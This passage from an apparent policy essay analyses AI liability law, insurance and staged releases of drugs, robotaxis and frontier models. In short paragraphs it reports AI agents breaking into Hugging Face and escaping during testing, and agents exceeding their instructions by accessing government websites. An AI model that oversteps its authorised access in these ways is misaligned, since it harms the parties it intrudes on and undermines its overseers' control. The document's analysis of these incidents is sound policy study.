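The second rule is the worst because it discourages testing. A company is liable only if it finds the defect and fails to fix it, so it can avoid liability by never looking. The third rule avoids this problem, but the court must work out, years after the company made its decision, which test was available, what it would have cost and how likely it was to find something. After an accident the missing test tends to look obvious, as it did after the Uber crash in Arizona. Strict liability lets the company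 decide which tests are worth running, and the company usually has better information than a judge.

The example also shows which risks "expensive foreseeability" would excuse. If the test cost more than the expected harm of $4.9 million, a sensible company would skip it. A company under strict liability would skip it too, but would still have to pay the victims if the defect appeared.

A company deciding whether to search for unknown kinds of harm needs to estimate only the chance that the search will find something serious, and it may be able to do so from earlier products. It does not need to know the probability of the harm itself, which the example put at 5%. OpenAI has run a search of this kind, using an automated system to look through conversations for misbehavior that was not on any list. The calculation fails when no test the company could run would reveal the harm. Liability can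 then still discourage the release, but it cannot improve safety by prompting the company to search.

### Who should have foreseen it

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that AI makes the incentive to remain ignorant especially harmful. Ordinary people predict one another's actions by imagining what they would do themselves, but this works badly for AI. One image classifier learned to recognize wolves by the snow in the background, a mistake few people would expect from a system that was usually right. Language models make the problem worse because their fluent answers lead people to credit them with human understanding. The paradox, as Rane describes it, is that developers could discover much of the strange behavior with enough time and money but have the least incentive to do so.

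Under Rane's proposal, courts would presume that AI behaves less predictably than people and that nobody should use it where its decisions could seriously hurt someone. A company could rebut these presumptions by publishing a thorough study of its model's behavior or by showing that outsiders had tested the model on a representative sample of real uses. It would also have to review the model again before anyone used it for a different purpose. The approach resembles *res ipsa loquitur*, an old doctrine of negligence law that lets a court infer carelessness from the accident itself when the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

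Making the better-informed party produce the evidence is sensible. Rane is wrong, however, that the main AI companies publish no tests of how their models could go wrong. OpenAI's system cards contain many, and SB 53 now requires reports on new frontier models. The more serious problem is that a company could benefit from disclosing a danger and doing nothing else. Rane suggests that a maker of driverless cars that shares data on its cars' failures around pedestrians might bear less responsibility for later accidents. In the worked example, that could allow a company to find the defect, publish it and save the $2 million a fix would cost. A pedestrian is unlikely to have read the report. Disclosure should count in a company's favor only if it helps somebody avoid the harm.

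*Benavides v. Tesla* is Rane's main example of a company blaming the user of its product. In 2019, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a junction in Florida and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. The driver had been looking for a dropped phone. Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention. Rane reports that the jury was unconvinced, but its August 2025 verdict accepted part of the argument, assigning two thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one third to Tesla. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim.

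The case is weaker evidence about unpredictable AI than it may seem. Engineers have long known that people stop paying attention when a machine does most of the work. Tesla could predict that some drivers would look away, even if it could not have predicted what the car would do at that junction, and the dispute was largely about whether it had done enough to keep them attentive. Many other accidents with AI also hurt people in familiar ways, even though the particular error is a surprise.

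### The development-risk defence

European law addressed undiscoverable defects long before modern AI. A 1985 directive required member states to make manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. But it allowed a development-risk defence, which let a manufacturer avoid liability if the scientific and technical knowledge available when it put the product on the market could not have revealed the defect.

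The test is objective, so a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by pleading its own ignorance or the low standards of its industry. The EU's Court of Justice added in 1997 that the knowledge must have been accessible. One of the court's advisers gave the example that a European manufacturer would not be expected to know of a discovery that a researcher in Manchuria published in a local Chinese-language journal.

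In the worked example the defence would fail because a test that would have found the defect existed, so the company would have a reason to run it. Cost is irrelevant to the defence, so it would fail even if the test cost $50 million. In that respect the law is stricter than "expensive foreseeability". If no existing science could have revealed the defect, the manufacturer pays nothing. That fits Calabresi's argument but does not fit the reply about surprises, because a company that regularly releases products with undiscoverable defects has no reason to release fewer.

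Whether a producer can use the defence for unknown risks depends largely on how specifically the court describes the defect. In 2001 the English High Court decided the claims of 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period no test could identify which bags were infected. The court rejected the defence because the risk was known. In 1999, however, an Amsterdam court had accepted it for blood infected with HIV, which the tests of the time could not detect so soon after the donor's infection.

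If courts follow the English decision, the defence will cover unknown kinds of harm but not known kinds whose rate is unknown. An AI developer could not use it for fabricated facts, because everyone knows that language models produce them, even though nobody can tell which answer will be wrong. If a model misbehaved in a way that nobody had seen before, a claimant could describe the defect as "unpredictable behavior", which every developer knows about, while the developer could describe it as the specific new behavior, which nobody had discovered. The outcome may depend on which description the court prefers.

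### The 2024 directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 law for products first sold or put into use in the EU after December 8, 2026. Its most important change for AI is that Article 4 defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or a remote server. Under the 1985 law, it was unclear whether strict liability applied to software on its own. The new directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

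A victim still has to show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. In the directive's introductory recitals, which explain its purpose, the European Union states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. This rejects the possibility, which worried Scherer, that a court would treat what a system learned after release as a superseding cause. A manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by warning of every conceivable side effect.

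The recitals leave open whether strict liability applies when software does harm through what it tells people. They describe AI systems as products but exclude information. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that an Austrian newspaper was not strictly liable for a health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. If a chatbot gives the same advice, a court will have to decide whether the software malfunctioned or merely gave bad information, and that decision will affect who is liable for much of the harm that chatbots can do.

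A victim who is entitled to compensation may still be unable to prove the case, because the company holds the evidence or nobody understands the model well enough. Under Article 9 of the European Union's directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose its evidence. Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of damage. The last presumption will be less useful for high-risk AI until the postponed duties of the EU AI Act begin to apply in 2027 and 2028.

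A further presumption covers complicated technology. If proving the defect or its link to the damage would be excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that the defect or link is likely. Machine learning is an example given in the recitals, under which a claimant need not describe the inner workings of an AI system to qualify. The company can try to rebut all of these presumptions. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers who advise companies on the directive, note that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their draft laws, which may make the presumption easier to use than the directive allows.

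The presumptions do not solve every problem of causation. Suppose a company makes 40% of the AI models that could have caused a certain kind of untraceable harm. If claimants must show that the company more likely than not caused their harm, it will never pay, although it caused 40% of the damage. Economists call such cases "recurring misses", according to Ben-Shahar. American courts met the problem with DES, a drug for pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters many years later. The daughters often could not discover which company had made their mothers' pills. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. A company with a 40% share then pays 40% of every claim, which gives it the right incentive overall, even though it pays some people it never harmed. The directive does not provide for liability by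 market share.

Article 11(1)(e) keeps the development-risk defence but changes the date for judging the state of knowledge, which can now be either when the product came onto the market or while the manufacturer still controlled it. Under Article 4, a manufacturer that can send out updates still has control, and most AI developers can. The European Union's recitals do not settle whether the word "or" lets a company choose the earlier, more favorable date, because one refers only to the period of control and another repeats both alternatives. If courts count the whole period of control, a developer that left its model unchanged after researchers discovered a problem could not plead that nobody had known of it at release. That would be a considerable improvement for products whose behavior becomes clear only in use.

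Manufacturers can also normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the cause was software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification under their control. They can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect.

Under Article 18, member states may keep existing laws that deny manufacturers the development-risk defence. They may also pass new ones, but only if these are limited to specific categories of product, proportionate and in the public interest. A government could therefore abolish the defence for some kinds of AI if it could justify doing so to the European Commission, which may give an opinion but cannot block the law.

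Most countries seem to accept the defence. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, listed nine that had chosen to keep it as of June 2026, some with exceptions. Finland has never had it, and its government's draft law of February 2026 would still exclude it, according to CMS's *Transposition time updates* (2026). The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that Hungary restricts the defence for medicines and Germany for genetically engineered products. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law by late summer, a few months before the deadline.

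Medicines provide some evidence of what happens without the defence. After thalidomide, West Germany passed a drug law in 1976 that makes manufacturers liable for serious injuries from medicines even if nobody could have discovered the danger. The law caps the total liability and requires companies to arrange insurance or a bank guarantee in advance. Germany has kept a large pharmaceutical industry under this rule for half a century. This makes it hard to believe that companies cannot operate without the defence, though it doesn't show that the rule costs them nothing.

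### What the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. Article 6 covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for them. The recitals also exclude discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses. A person who loses a job because of a biased hiring program, Rane's other main example, could not claim.

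The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped with some of these claims. It would have kept negligence law but made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, to prove that a company's fault had led to an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

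The debate resumed the following year because of AI agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Strict product liability fits such a case poorly because the victim is a company, and an agent that escapes during testing may run on a model not yet on the market. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that harm during tests has become central to the European discussion.

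On October 22, 2026, the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen in the European Parliament split over the question. The Socialists called the withdrawal a mistake and urged the Commission to bring the rules back. The Greens wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which people would call "cheap, dangerous junk" and not an innovation. Arba Kokalari, a center-right Swedish member, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act. Stanciuc also reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

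Kokalari's answer misses part of the problem, because the AI Act lets authorities fine companies but does not compensate their victims. But Hugging Face could already sue for negligence under national law, so a new directive would mainly make such a claim easier to prove. That would help victims who cannot afford experts more than it would help a technology company. The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss, a German member of the center-right, is among those who have spoken of gaps in the law since the incidents, according to an interview Jahangir published with Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute.

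### Companies that cannot pay

In the last row of the worked example, a company with $10 million skips a worthwhile test even under strict liability. The company is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the full damages. Its 5% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of only $500,000, which is less than the test costs. A company runs the test only if 5% of its assets exceeds $1.1 million, so any company with less than $22 million will skip it.

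*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes this situation mathematically. An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Under strict liability, injurers with few enough assets take no care, and those with more assets take more care. They also engage in too many dangerous activities. Shavell's example is an electric company worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

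Negligence works somewhat better here, provided that the court sets the right standard, because a company that takes proper care escapes liability. Suppose the test in the example finds the defect only 80% of the time. Testing and fixing now cost an expected $1.08 million and leave a 1% chance of harm. Under strict liability, testing reduces the company's chance of losing its assets from 5% to 1%, so it is worth the cost only for companies with more than $27 million. Under negligence, the chance of having to pay falls from 5% to zero, so companies with more than $21.6 million will test. The difference is modest, and it disappears if courts excuse companies that did not test.

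An AI company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, either because the company is small or because the harm is very large. A start-up that adapts a model for medical advice may have few assets. The biggest developers could pay for most accidents, but not for a disaster that costs trillions. A company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so it would treat a $5 trillion harm as if it were a tenth of its real size.

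### Insurance

Insurance is central to Howell's alternative to regulation, but companies that can't pay for the harm they cause have less reason to buy it. If the injurer with $30,000 insures against the full $100,000, 70% of the premium covers losses the victim would otherwise have borne. Shavell shows that injurers with assets below a certain level buy no coverage, even if they dislike risk and the price is fair.

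A government can require insurance. In the worked example, the company with $10 million would have to buy $100 million of coverage, at a fair price of $5 million if it doesn't test. Testing and fixing any defect would remove the risk and reduce the company's total cost to $1.1 million, so it tests. This works only if the insurer can check that the test took place. When insurers can't observe how careful a company is, coverage makes the company less careful, because the insurer will pay for its mistakes.

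Insurers also need to know how likely losses are to occur together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year because of an AI error. The expected total is $100 million. If the errors are independent, the insurer will usually pay between $80 million and $120 million, and it can budget for this as Knight's champagne producers budgeted for burst bottles. If all 10,000 businesses use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing that year and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The expected total is still $100 million, but a $10 billion payout could bankrupt the insurer.

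This helps to explain the exclusions that Trout describes. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurance start-up Armilla, however, began selling coverage through Lloyd's of London for losses from chatbots and other AI tools that perform worse than they did in initial tests. Insurers seem willing to cover the risk that a measured failure rate will get worse, but reluctant to offer open-ended coverage for whatever an AI might do.

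Nuclear power shows how an industry can share a risk that no insurer would accept alone. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must carry private insurance, now $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants. But the law caps what the industry pays, so the public bears the risk of damage above that total.

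In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a different way to make AI companies take account of disasters they could never pay for. Courts would add punitive damages when a company causes a smaller harm in a way that could have led to a catastrophe. Suppose that releasing a model carelessly creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $100 million, and a 1% chance of a smaller accident of a similar kind. If courts add $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the company expects to pay 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. This gives it roughly the same incentive to be careful as if it could pay for the disaster.

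Weil would pair this with strict liability for especially dangerous AI and compulsory insurance. The proposal is ingenious because it can take effect before any catastrophe happens. But it would require courts to estimate the chance of disaster, which is very difficult because there are no records to base an estimate on. A jury that thought the chance was 1 in 100,000 would set the punitive damages at $1 billion, while one that thought it was 1 in 1,000 would set them at $100 billion, which could again exceed what the company can pay. American law also normally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Finally, the method does little to deter catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by a smaller accident.

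### Liability and innovation

Companies often warn that stricter liability will stop them from developing new products. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo tested this in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), using a sudden change in the market for medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek, a small American company, sold jaw implants containing Teflon, a plastic made by DuPont. Many of the implants broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and the patients sued DuPont instead.

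DuPont won nearly all of the cases, but defending them cost far more than the company could earn from selling Teflon for implants, since each implant had contained only a few cents' worth. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical technologies before and after the suppliers withdrew. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. The suppliers' own patenting of new plastics did not change significantly, probably because implants were a tiny part of their business.

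The comparison with other medical technologies is fairly convincing evidence that liability caused the fall. But like Peltzman's count of new drugs, it does not show how much the lost inventions were worth, and some of them may have been dangerous. Earlier work by Galasso and Luo found that liability can also encourage invention. When American states limited the damages that patients could win from doctors and hospitals, inventors patented fewer medical devices. Doctors who face lawsuits want equipment that helps them avoid mistakes, so liability can create a market for safer technology.

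The implant case suggests that the effect on innovation depends heavily on who has to pay. Patients sued DuPont partly because Vitek had no money left, so the judgment-proof problem moved the risk to a supplier that had little control over the implants and little to gain from them. Something similar could happen in AI if a start-up builds a dangerous product on a large developer's model and then goes bankrupt. The developer might respond by refusing to serve medical companies. But it has more control than DuPont did, because it can monitor how customers use its model and cut off access, and it often earns more when customers use the model more.

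The 2024 directive makes the manufacturer of a component liable only if the component itself was defective. It also lets a larger manufacturer agree not to reclaim damages from a small software company, but the agreement does not reduce what the victim can recover. The US Congress responded to the shortage of implant materials with a 1998 law that protects suppliers from most lawsuits over implants they did not make. The law helped manufacturers obtain materials again, but a patient whose implant maker has gone bankrupt may now have nobody to sue.

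## Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the maker tries a product on a small group first. If someone in that group is unexpectedly injured, the maker can stop before many more people use the product. A patient whose implant maker has gone bankrupt would have been safer if the implant had been released this way.

### Designing the stages

The maker or a regulator has to choose the first users. The safest choice is people who can recognize a fault, report it and recover from it, such as healthy volunteers or a company's own staff. These people often differ from the eventual users, so a good result with them may not carry over. A larger stage can reveal rarer harms, but it can also hurt more people. Each stage has to last long enough for harms to appear.

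Someone also has to decide what result would stop the next stage, preferably before the current one begins, because a company that has announced a launch date can usually find a reason to dismiss an unwelcome result. For the same reason, it is risky to leave the decision to the company. Regulators tend to be too cautious, because the public sees the injuries from a product they allowed but rarely notices the people who would have benefited from one they held back.

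Even a small stage can expose too many people at once. In March 2006, a clinic in London gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers, about ten minutes apart. Within hours all six were critically ill, though they survived. If the clinic had treated one volunteer and waited a day, it would have injured one person instead of six. European guidance now recommends such a wait when researchers first give a new drug to humans.

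### A harm that strikes once in 50,000 uses

Suppose a product seriously injures someone once in every 50,000 uses, and nobody knows this. The chance of at least one injury in a stage of n uses is 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^n. The rule of three is based on the same arithmetic.

| Uses in the stage | Chance of at least one injury | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 86% | 2 |
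| 10 million | Nearly 100% | 200 |

The first stage will almost certainly miss the rarer harm, but it is still worth having because it would reveal a harm that occurs once in 100 uses after about ten injuries. The second stage will probably reveal the rarer harm after about two injuries.

If the maker stops at the end of the first stage that shows an injury, the three stages result in about 28 injuries on average, compared with 200 if it starts with 10 million uses. Nearly all of that average comes from the 13% chance that neither of the first two stages shows an injury. Adding a stage of 1 million uses between the second and the last reduces the average to fewer than 5. The weak point of the original plan is therefore the jump from 100,000 to 10 million uses, which a regulator could identify without knowing anything about the product.

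These figures assume that somebody notices every injury and connects it to the product. If people report only one injury in ten, the chance of learning about any injury in the second stage falls from 86% to 18%. Injuries that also have other causes are even harder to detect. Suppose the product causes an illness that 1 in 10,000 people get anyway. Among 100,000 users, the maker should expect 12 cases instead of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 10 million, it should expect 1,200 instead of 1,000, a difference far too large to be due to chance, but by then the product has made 200 people ill.

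The plan fails if injuries take much longer to appear than the stages last. Suppose the harm takes two years to develop and each of the three stages lasts three months. The second group finishes in month 6 and the third in month 9. The first injury will probably appear in the second group, between months 27 and 30. By then the third group will have completed its 10 million uses, and about 200 more people will fall ill even if the maker withdraws the product immediately. The only remedy within the procedure is to keep the second stage open for more than two years. Regulators can justify that wait without identifying the harm, but they need some reason to expect that harm could take that long to appear.

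### Drug trials

Medicines have the oldest and strictest system of stages. Before an American company first gives a new drug to people, it must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people and is mainly meant to find a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 typically involves 300 to 3,000 and lasts one to four years.

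The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25% to 30% of the rest pass phase 3. Only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter the trials complete them. Companies thought each of these drugs promising enough to pay for human trials, so the failure rate shows that testing in stages reveals much that they had not predicted. But many of the drugs fail because they don't work or because the company runs out of money, so the rate is a weaker measure of how well trials detect danger. A phase 3 trial of 3,000 people has only about a 6% chance of showing a side effect that strikes 1 in 50,000.

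Since 1992 the FDA has used *accelerated approval* for some drugs that treat serious diseases. A company can sell such a drug once it shows that the drug improves a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement such as tumor size that doctors think is likely to predict a real benefit. While the drug is on sale, the company must run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients actually live longer or feel better.

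The later trials have often confirmed the benefit, but far from always. The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals from December 1992 to December 2021, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. It converted 44 of the 52 from the first decade to ordinary approval, 44 of the 59 from the second, and 51 of the 167 from the third. The third decade's figure is low partly because many of those trials had not finished.

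Cancer drugs account for most of the recent accelerated approvals. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) followed 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. By November 2024, the FDA had accepted that 51 of them helped patients, companies had withdrawn 16, and results were still pending for 23. Only 27 of the 90 had been shown to extend patients' lives.

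One reason for the gap between 51 and 27 is that a confirmatory trial may use another surrogate. Of 38 drugs in *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, a study of accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2017, 23 had confirmatory trials that relied only on surrogates. Measuring tumor size a second time doesn't show whether a drug prolongs patients' lives or helps them in other ways, such as by reducing pain.

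Naci and colleagues also estimated the effects of early access for patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for people aged 65 and over. About 179,000 of them received the drugs early and gained roughly 76,000 years of life in total. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. About 30,000 patients received drugs for uses that companies later withdrew. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. The estimate relies on a model that projects survival beyond what the trials measured, but the gain was probably uneven across drugs. Early access did a lot of good, mostly through a few drugs, and the surrogates did not indicate in advance which drugs these would be.

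A company that is already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that might end the sales. For the 38 drugs, the FDA typically allowed about four years for the confirmatory trials. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that eventually won ordinary approval, and found that trials of the most beneficial drugs tended to finish soonest. A slow trial is therefore a warning sign, and probably a stronger one than the study could measure, because it left out drugs that never won ordinary approval. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. This is sensible, because a company has the strongest reason to start the trial before it can sell the drug.

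### Driverless cars in California

Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, pedestrians don't consent to the risk of sharing a street with driverless cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues three permits in sequence. The first lets a company test its cars with a human driver ready to take over, the second lets it test them without one, and the third lets it offer the cars to the public. A separate commission decides whether the company may charge passengers.

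In August 2023 that commission let Cruise and its competitor Waymo charge for rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. Eleven weeks later, the DMV suspended both of the company's driverless permits because of the October crash in which a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian. Cruise could still test with human drivers, so the suspension in effect moved it back to the first stage. The company never recovered its position, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

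The DMV suspended Cruise partly because, it said, the video the company first showed its officials ended before the dragging began. Cruise disputed this. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. Either way, the regulator's decision about the next stage depended on information from a company that stood to lose by disclosing it.

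Waymo's case was less drastic. In early November 2026, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol roadblock that was slowing traffic. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on freeways, citing repeated entries into active construction zones (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

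The ban applies to Waymo's permits for public service and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), so it apparently still allows tests with a human at the wheel. Waymo kept its taxis running on city streets. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it also paused freeway rides in other states, which California's order did not require.

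This is a good use of stages because the DMV withdrew permission only for the condition that caused trouble. It also shows how hard it is to judge when a company is ready to advance again. Waymo's cars had driven into freeway construction zones in May, and the company had already accepted restrictions and made corrections. The DMV will lift the new restriction once Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3 million freeway miles without an incident to show that its cars enter a closed zone less than once per million miles, and those roads would need enough construction to make the test fair.

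Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). But an average over all roads doesn't show whether the cars are safe on freeways. If human drivers crashed equally often everywhere, an 82% reduction would be compatible with cars that were 92% safer than humans on 95% of their miles and twice as dangerous on the other 5%. Nothing suggests that Waymo's freeway driving is that bad, but a separate stage for freeways is meant to measure their crash rate separately.

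### GPT-2 and its successors

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. In February it described the full 1.5-billion-parameter model but published only a version less than a tenth that size, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

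OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, which made the stages weaker than those of a drug trial. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI could not control who used it or take it back. The lack of misuse of a small model was also limited evidence about how people would use a larger one that wrote more convincingly. In August 2019, before OpenAI had finished, two graduate students released their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the episode doesn't show whether the stages would have prevented harm.

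Companies now usually keep frontier models on their own computers and give some customers access before others. In June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, at the request of the Trump administration. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). An executive order had asked AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for review.

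In September OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorized behavior. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after announcing the delay.

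Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further in November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm. It had also delayed full use of one model by its own staff while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). And it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the postponement, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

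Anthropic also added an internal stage. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models. The delay is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build more capable successors that then build better ones.

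Critics think 14 days is far too short for that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a forecasting model of AI progress to estimate the effect of waiting. They estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The exact numbers depend on a speculative forecast, but the explanation is plausible.

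A waiting period can also serve as a stage of testing, but its value then depends on what happens during it. Suppose that 1,000 employees each give the new model 20 ordinary tasks a day for ten working days, and that someone checks the records. If a particular serious failure appears in none of the 200,000 tasks, it probably occurs in fewer than 1 in 67,000 tasks of that kind. That would be useful evidence. The 14 days are also much longer than the three that Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra. But the company learns nothing if the model sits unused for two weeks, and even heavy use would miss a harm that develops slowly.

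### Waiting while competitors release

A company that voluntarily adds a stage loses time. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Suppose two companies are each ready to release a model, and a two-month trial with a small group would save each of them $100 million in later lawsuits and repairs. If only one waits, it loses $200 million in profit to the other. If both wait, each loses only $20 million, because customers have nowhere better to go. Each company does better by releasing immediately, whatever its rival does. If the rival releases, waiting would lose the company $200 million to save $100 million. If the rival waits, the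 company would gain $80 million by waiting too, but $200 million by releasing. Both therefore release immediately, although a rule that made both wait would leave each of them $80 million better off.

Amodei accepts that competition pushes companies toward carelessness but thinks it can also make them more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the example, waiting is the better choice whatever the rival does only if a reputation for caution is worth more than $120 million. It might be worth that much to companies that compete for a small number of researchers. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay either. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement,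 although one day's price can move for many reasons.

The record so far is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models within about two months of each other, to their own real disadvantage, though no law required it. But they acted after a summer of alarming incidents, under heavy political pressure, and while the heads of several competitors were also calling for a slower pace. These conditions may not last. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier commitments to pause unilaterally, and the organizers of a statement criticizing the company cited that decision in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

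Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a pause delays a company's work or just comes at a convenient time. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of training and would have used its computers for other work anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has given outside evaluators such as METR access similar to its employees', and these evaluators could help answer such questions if they are free to publish what they find.

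Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that the company asking everyone to slow down is currently winning. Amodei's motives matter less if the rule binds everyone, and he has asked for such a rule, including mandatory tests by government agencies or organizations they license. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the government could also block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

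An American law would solve the problem in the example only if both companies were American. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. This objection applies to slowing AI as a whole. A stage of a few weeks or months for each new model fits within the lead, and it is still worth having if most of the harm it prevents would come from the releasing company's own model.

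### Harm before release

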